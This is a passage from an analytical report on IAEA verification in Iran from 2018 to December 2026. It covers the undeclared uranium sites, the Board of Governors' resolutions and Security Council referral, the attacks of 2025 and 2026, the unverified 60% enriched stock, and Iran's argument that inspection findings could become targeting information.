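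Inspectors could not repair this record simply by returning, as centrifuge production shows. Under the deal they kept a running account of the rotors Iran made, used and broke. After February 2021 they had no figures for production. If Iran had readmitted them to the workshops, they could have counted every machine it showed them, but it might have had more. To rule that out, they would have needed production logs and records of material purchases, most of which Iran would have supplied itself.

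A small error in that count could matter a great deal. By May 2025 Iran had installed more than 110 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, at Natanz and Fordow. Two of the cascades at Fordow, with up to 350 centrifuges in total, were turning 20% enriched uranium into more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month. At that rate, they produced a significant quantity about every five weeks.

Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was nearly eight times the deal's limit in June 2020, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog has 'serious concern' at Iran denying inspections* (2020). Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. By May 2025 its total stock was about 46 times the limit and included 408.6 kg enriched to 60%. That material contained up to 245 kg of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities, compared with at most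 4.5 kg in Iran's entire stock in May 2018.

Iran maintains, correctly, that the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. It also maintains that its work serves peaceful needs, but this is hard to reconcile with what it did with the material, since all but 2 kg of the 60% uranium was in the gas form that centrifuges use.

In September 2023 Iran also barred several experienced inspectors. In February 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permits this, but described serious damage to the Agency's work, particularly at the enrichment plants. Iran answered that 125 inspectors remained and that it had acted in response to what Britain, France and Germany had done on the Board. The number does not address the Agency's complaint, which was about lost expertise, and Iran's explanation amounts to admitting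 retaliation.

Modified Code 3.1 is part of both disputes. Iran treats it as a voluntary measure under the deal, which mentions it. The Agency replies that Iran accepted the rule in 2003, twelve years before the deal, and that Article 39 of the safeguards agreement allows changes only by mutual consent. The Agency has the better legal case. The practical consequence became clear on 12 June 2025, when Iran announced a new enrichment site, as DW reported. Under the 1976 rule, Iran could start building such a site without giving the Agency its design.

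### Uranium at undeclared sites

Israeli agents took Iran's archive of nuclear weapons records from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it on 30 April, eight days before the American withdrawal. The records described the Amad Plan, the weapons project that Iran halted in 2003. Netanyahu argued that Iran had preserved the knowledge for later use, and he promised to share the files with the IAEA, according to Iran Watch's *Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu Unveils Iran's Atomic Archive*. In response, the Agency repeated its 2015 finding that it had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009, according to RFE/RL. VOA's *U.S. Withdraws From Iran Deal* reported that Trump cited the archive as proof that Iran had pursued nuclear weapons. The archive did not show that Iran was breaking the deal's enrichment limits.

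In September 2018 Netanyahu named a second warehouse, in Tehran's Turquzabad district, and urged inspectors to go there. Daily Sabah (2018) reported that an American official supported the call. Amano replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that the Agency "does not take any information at face value" and sends inspectors only when needed. Inspectors went in February 2019. The wait gave Iran time to alter the ground, and satellite images had shown scraping and landscaping there since early November. But even an immediate visit would have come too late for the containers, because Iran had dismantled some and moved others before the end of the summer or soon afterwards. The inspectors' samples contained processed natural uranium, low enriched uranium and slightly depleted uranium.

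By August 2019 the Agency had sent Iran questions about possible uranium work at three more places. Iran did not answer, and in January 2020 it refused visits to two of them, Varamin and a site near Abadeh that the Agency calls Marivan. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), Iran argued that the Board had closed all questions about the past in 2015. The Agency replied that it was asking under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The Board's 2015 decision had not excused Iran from declaring any uranium that inspectors might find later.

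Iran also objected to the source. Its *Communication dated 4 March 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020) argued that papers Israel claimed to have seized in a secret operation were not authentic and could not oblige Iran to open a site. This objection is serious because a hostile government can forge documents or supply genuine ones selectively, and the accused state may have no way to question the source. The Agency says it checks such material against other information and reaches its own assessment.

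At Marivan, for example, the Agency had photographs of bunkers. Iran called the photographs fabricated, but inspectors found that they matched both satellite images and what they saw when they visited. Iran said another part of the site had served a mine run with a foreign organisation and had stood abandoned from 1994 to 2018. Satellite images contradicted that account, and the foreign state concerned told the Agency that nothing in the information Iran had provided linked the mining work to the uranium particles.

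Iran admitted inspectors to both sites after reaching an agreement with Grossi in August 2020, and samples from both contained processed uranium. These results did not depend on Israel's word. In its fullest account of the samples and Iran's answers, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the Agency reached these conclusions about the four sites:

- **Varamin.** The Agency concluded that Iran had run a pilot plant here from 1999 to 2003 to process uranium ore and convert it. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, but neither the satellite images nor the samples supported this.
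- **Turquzabad.** Containers from Varamin eventually came here. But Varamin could not account for the enriched and depleted particles, so those must have come from another, unknown place. They resembled particles that had entered Iran on imported centrifuge parts.
- **Marivan.** The evidence was consistent with explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium, and the Agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding.
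- **Lavisan-Shian.** Iran had drilled at least one disc of natural uranium metal here in 2003 and treated the flakes chemically. It had since levelled the site, so inspectors did not ask to return. They searched for the disc at a declared laboratory but could neither find it nor exclude that Iran had melted it down.

Iran's main explanation for the particles was that saboteurs had planted them. Israel's record of covert action in Iran makes this more plausible than it sounds, but Iran offered no evidence for it in 2022. Sabotage also would not explain why Iran demolished buildings at Marivan just after it learned of the results from Turquzabad. Iran said a private buyer had knocked them down for scrap metal.

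The Agency also found that waste from uranium metal experiments Iran carried out between 1995 and 2000 held less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. Measurement error could not explain the difference, so some of the uranium had gone elsewhere. Iran rejected the calculation.

The inquiry was separate from the deal, but it became harder when Iran ended the deal's monitoring. Inspectors had used the Additional Protocol to enter Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. After February 2021 they could no longer use it to look for the unknown place the other particles had come from.

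### Six votes

The Board took up the undeclared sites in six resolutions.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 | Agreed in August to admit inspectors to two sites |
| 8 June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Removed the deal's cameras and monitors |
| 17 November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Began enriching to 60% at Fordow |
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Installed more advanced centrifuges at Fordow |
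| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Raised output of 60% enriched uranium |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Announced a new enrichment site |

The majority shrank as the inspectors' evidence grew, although the totals are not strictly comparable because the Board's membership changes every year. A loss of access or an expansion of enrichment followed each resolution after the first.

The Board's censure of Iran in November 2024 is the best example for those who think pressure backfired. Earlier that month, Grossi and Iranian leaders had discussed halting the growth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and on 16 November inspectors confirmed that Iran had begun to prepare for the halt. The Board censured Iran five days later. Iran then abandoned the halt, sharply increased production in December, and rejected four experienced inspectors it had earlier agreed to consider. By May 2025 the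 stock had more than doubled. Iran can fairly say that the Agency lost something because of the vote, but the halt was voluntary and would not have answered any questions about the undeclared sites.

### The finding of June 2025

In the same November resolution, the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment by spring 2025, and he delivered it on 31 May (GOV/2025/25). He concluded that the sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme carried out by Iran until the early 2000s" (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). He also concluded that Iran had then kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and that the whereabouts of these items were unknown.

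Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, set out the new details and argued for referral to the Security Council. The Agency now judged that Iran had used uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, and had carried out four explosive tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. Iran had also planned a "cold test" of a complete device with a core that cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but the Agency did not know whether this took place. The samples are strong evidence that uranium was present at undeclared sites, but they cannot show what Iran tested with explosives. For that, the Agency depended much more on documents and photographs.

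On 12 June the Board adopted resolution GOV/2025/38, which Britain, France, Germany and the United States had proposed. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material was non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Diplomats said reporting Iran would take a second resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

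Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iranian officials said that the Agency had supplied the pretext. Iran had already called the assessment political in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 June. It complained that Grossi had relied on Israeli fabrications and reopened questions about two sites that the Agency no longer treated as outstanding. It also said that its security services had found new signs of sabotage, and promised supporting documents later. The Agency had said since 2022 that its technical conclusions about the two sites stood even where it had stopped asking questions.

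Politics did affect the timing of the assessment. The four sponsors had pushed for it, and in October 2025 the three European governments would lose their power to restore UN sanctions. The assessment's link to the attack is weaker. The Board had set the deadline for the report in November 2024, seven months before the attack, and Netanyahu said he had ordered attack preparations that same month. Grossi later called it absurd to suppose that an IAEA report had caused a war, and said that little in the report was new.

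Iran's most damaging charge was that the Agency had passed confidential information to Israel. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and said these showed that the Agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The public evidence is thin, because the documents' authenticity rests on the word of Iran's intelligence services and Israel could have learned the names in other ways. The Security Council, for example, had named Fakhrizadeh in a public sanctions list in 2007. According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. In its reply, Iran accused Grossi of "slanderous language" in his account of Iran's cooperation.

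Days after the attack, Grossi told CNN that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Grossi had spoken too late. But Grossi had already written on 31 May that the Agency had no credible indications of a current undeclared structured programme, and Iran had quoted the sentence on 3 June. The Board left that sentence out of its resolution, and Iran's reply did not mention Grossi's warning that he could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

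## What can inspectors still establish after the attacks of 2025 and 2026?

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found the country non-compliant. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The IAEA halted its inspections on the first day, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. They have not seen Iran's 60% enriched uranium since.

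### The last count

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, of which 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%. The second figure is well supported, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that material and the Agency calculated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records.

The uranium enriched to 60% made up less than a twentieth of the stock by weight, but it was by far the most dangerous part. Its 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. Most of the enrichment work was also done, since natural uranium has about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235 and this material had fewer than one.

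The Agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Its guidelines therefore call for monthly checks of such material, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The Agency told Iran at the end of July 2025 that the check was overdue, and by early December 2026 nearly 18 months had passed without one. The one-month goal is the Agency's own target, not a deadline in Iran's safeguards agreement, but it reflects how quickly a state could turn such material into parts for a bomb.

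If inspectors returned, they could weigh the containers of enriched uranium, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the figures for June 2025. They have no comparable figures for centrifuges, because they have been unable to track production since February 2021. Even a shortfall in uranium would be hard to interpret, because bombs may have burst or buried some containers. Iran could also blame the bombs for the absence of material it had moved, much as it blamed leaking valves for missing uranium gas in 2003.

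### From withdrawal to Bushehr alone

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In late August inspectors returned to Bushehr, a nuclear power plant on the Gulf coast that had not been bombed.

On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the Board that the text was not public because it dealt with carrying out safeguards (IAEA (2025)). According to the Agency's later account, inspectors would give notice of visits to undamaged facilities in the usual way. Iran would first report on the condition of damaged facilities and the uranium in them "at the earliest possible time". Specialists from both sides would also review how to inspect each facility. The agreement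 was valuable because Iran accepted a procedure covering every declared site, including the bombed ones, though it gave inspectors no new rights.

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile started the snapback procedure. The Security Council passed no resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted, and the Board treats the Council's six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 as in force again since 28 September 2025. Iran calls the restoration "null and void", and Russia and China also reject it. The three European governments have the better reading of the rules, because they had never left the 2015 deal and its negotiators designed the procedure so that no permanent member could block it. But sanctions work poorly when two permanent members do not recognise them. Snapback mainly gave inspectors more work they could not do, since the Agency must now verify that Iran has suspended all enrichment, reprocessing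 and heavy water projects, as the Council's resolutions require.

On 20 November 2025 the Board told Iran to account for its uranium and asked Grossi to report on the stock every quarter. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to The Caspian Post's *Iran and Seven Other Countries Release Joint Statement at IAEA*. Russia had objected that nothing in Grossi's latest report called for a resolution (Russian delegation to the IAEA's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025)). Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement by letter the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, treats the vote as the trigger, which is true of the letter, but Iran had already called the agreement void about a week earlier. The cancellation changed less than either side implied, because Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged facilities for three more months.

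| Period | What inspectors reached | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Nothing | Bombing, then Iran's law on cooperation |
| 27 August to 12 November 2025 | 7 of the 13 undamaged facilities | Cairo agreement and snapback |
| 13 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 5 more undamaged facilities | Iran's cancellation of the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February to early June 2026 | Bushehr, on 1–3 June | New war |
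| Early June to early September 2026 | Nothing | US-Iran memorandum, then renewed fighting |
| September to November 2026 | Bushehr | Referral to the Security Council |

By the end of February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities. The exception, a power plant in early construction, held no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the eight facilities damaged in June 2025 or the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The count of 12 out of 13 overstates Iran's cooperation, because Iran kept inspectors away from all the enrichment plants and all the uranium enriched to 60%.

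The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two days earlier, Grossi had attended indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva, and technical talks were due to follow in Vienna within days. The June 2025 attack had also come during nuclear negotiations, as Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026) points out. The new strikes on nuclear sites were smaller. They damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked much of the heavy water plant near Arak. According to the IAEA, Iran also reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates between 17 March and 4 April. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

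In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad, but they immediately disagreed about inspections. Grossi said that the memorandum required access, while Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). Grossi dismissed the dispute as a "war of words" and predicted that inspectors would get in (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). He was wrong, at least for 2026. By Iran's account, the United States broke the memorandum and resumed its attacks three weeks after signing it.

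On 7 December 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and Iran's Supreme Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He also said Iran had the expertise to rebuild what the attacks had damaged.

### What satellites can and cannot show

Without inspectors in the country, the Agency depends heavily on commercial satellite images. These show damaged buildings, fresh earthworks and vehicles, but not what the vehicles are carrying or what is happening underground, where Iran kept its most important material.

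The tunnels at Isfahan are the best example of the limits of satellite imagery. Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there before the war. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and asked to verify the material inside. The traffic could have meant that Iran was removing uranium, clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance. Satellite images would be unlikely to show which, because the material is so compact. As solid UF6, all of the 60% uranium weighs about 650 kg and has a volume of about 130 litres. Iran would have to divide it among many small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few trucks could still carry it.

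In March 2026 Grossi nevertheless said that the Agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In July he told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the stock was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) gives the Agency's figure for one site as more than 200 kg. These are informed guesses. The Agency has written in its formal reports that it cannot provide "any information" on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Even if 200 kg is where Grossi thinks it is, the remaining 240 kg would contain more than five significant quantities.

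The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant is a harder case, because inspectors have no earlier visit to compare with. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, hours after the Board's vote, and agreed to an inspection the next day, but the bombing prevented it. Diplomats believe that the plant is in the same tunnel network, but in November 2026 the Agency still did not know its exact location or whether it held uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has said only that the plant was "subjected to" attack. Even a small working plant could matter, as the output of just two cascades at Fordow showed before the war.

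In June 2026 the IAEA listed what it could not verify:

- **Enrichment.** Whether Iran has suspended it, including research.
- **Reprocessing.** Whether Iran has stopped all work on separating plutonium. In late 2025 inspectors could still rule this out at two facilities in Tehran, but they lost that access after February.
- **The uranium stock.** Its size. In February the Agency had limited this entry to the damaged facilities, but in June it dropped the qualification.
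- **Heavy water.** Whether Iran has suspended all related projects.
- **Centrifuges.** How many Iran has, and how much related equipment.

None of this is evidence that Iran is building a bomb. But in its annual safeguards review for 2025, the Agency could not draw a conclusion about the declared uranium it had been unable to check. In 2018 it could still confirm that Iran was not diverting declared material, and the uncertainty was limited to what Iran might be hiding.

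### The second referral

The Board's majorities for resolutions on Iran grew as inspectors lost access. On 10 June 2026 it voted by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of Iran's uranium and the access to verify it (IAEA). On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The Board's membership changes only once a year, after the September meeting, so the same states were on the Board for the November, June and September votes. Over that period, a net four of them moved from abstaining to supporting the Western drafts.

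The referral rests on the Board's finding of June 2025, which concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium at undeclared sites. The Board made that finding before the attacks, so it does not cover Iran's later refusal to let inspectors into the damaged facilities. That refusal does explain why the referral came when it did. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government, speaking for the four sponsors, describes the referral as a statutory duty that the Board had repeatedly postponed to give Iran time. The sponsors argued that Iran had used the time to shut inspectors out altogether, so more delay would achieve nothing.

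In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), objected that the Agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. But the finding was about undeclared material and Iran's lack of cooperation. The absence of a reported diversion also offers little reassurance about the period since June 2025, because inspectors could not have detected one. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. He was wrong about the legal basis, but the sponsors made his argument easier by talking so much about access, and Iran could then tell the public that the Board was punishing it for the war.

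The Security Council met on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for immediate access. Observers have seen the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The referral could also add less than in 2006 because, in the Western view, snapback had already restored the UN sanctions. Iran had threatened to retaliate, but it had little access left to withdraw, and inspectors returned to Bushehr in the following months.

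### Is inspection impossible?

Iran says that it has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them. Najafi cited two rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 covers cases where the loss of something indispensable makes a treaty impossible to carry out. Article 62 covers an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Both are hard to use, and the International Court of Justice rejected both in 1997, when Hungary relied on them to abandon a dam project on the Danube. Both are also grounds for suspending or ending a treaty, which Najafi said Iran had not done, and they are hard to reconcile with a law that suspends cooperation.

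The facts also count against the claim, because Iran seems much more unwilling than unable to cooperate. Much of what the Agency wants does not require entering a bombed building. Iran owes it a written report on the damaged facilities and their uranium, and in February 2026 the Agency offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the Iranian nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Iran supplied neither the report nor the design. It kept the damaged sites closed for the eight months between the two wars while opening others, and it let inspectors into Bushehr two months after reporting attacks there.

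Iran has a stronger case about danger. It told the Agency in February 2026 that removing the threat of attack would make more cooperation possible, and Grossi replied that Iran could not make safeguards conditional on this. He was right about the law, but war broke out 25 days later and the Agency stopped its inspections again. Najafi also noted, accurately, that the Agency had been the first to stop inspections in 2025, though it was asking to return within weeks.

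The four Western powers rely on Grossi's view that no "technical or nuclear safety reason" keeps inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). That view covers radiation, chemicals and rubble, but not the risk of another air strike. One of the four, the United States, was at war with Iran, and its forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the September vote. Britain, France and Germany can say that they took no part in the strikes. Only the United States and Israel could promise not to bomb a site while inspectors were working there, and such a promise would remove Iran's best argument for keeping inspectors out.

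### Inspection findings as targeting information

In November 2026 Iran gave another reason for keeping inspectors out. It said that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what they found, and that there was no "solid guarantee" that the findings would not be used in new attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* also mentions Iran's complaint about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran had said in September that earlier breaches of confidentiality at the Agency had helped saboteurs (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)). There is little public evidence for Iran's older allegations of leaks, but its new argument does not depend on a leak.

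In its November 2025 resolution, the Board asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. His reports go to all 35 Board members and to the Security Council, and the Board made the February and June 2026 reports public within a week. If inspectors found the 60% uranium and Grossi reported its location as the Board asked, the United States would learn where it was.

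American and Israeli planners already know the declared sites, since they have bombed them, but they may not know which tunnel holds the uranium, how much of it survived, or where the Isfahan plant is. An attacker would want those details. Secrecy is also risky, because uncertainty about the uranium could become a reason for new strikes. But Iran has reason to doubt that openness would protect it, since inspectors were regularly checking its uranium stock when Israel attacked in June 2025.

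Existing rules offer some protection for sensitive information. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement forbids the Agency to pass on what it learns, except to the Board, and then only as far as the Agency's work requires. The Board could therefore drop its request for locations and ask Grossi only for totals and enrichment levels. He would share the locations only with the few staff who need them. Other governments would have to take more on trust, as they did under the 2015 deal, when Amano refused to say which places inspectors had visited. Under Article 8, Iran can also ask the Agency to examine especially sensitive designs on Iranian premises, so that no copy leaves the country. The Agency's offer to meet in Tehran came close to this.

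These measures would meet Iran's objection to the Board's reports, but they would not stop spying. American intelligence tapped ElBaradei's telephone calls two decades ago, and a satellite could follow inspectors' cars to the right tunnel. Iran therefore has a reasonable case for negotiating over how the Agency handles information about locations, but a weak case for refusing to say how much uranium it still has. Grossi had offered to discuss arrangements for the damaged sites that took account of Iran's security concerns. In February 2026 he told Iran that the Agency had received no reply about starting those discussions.
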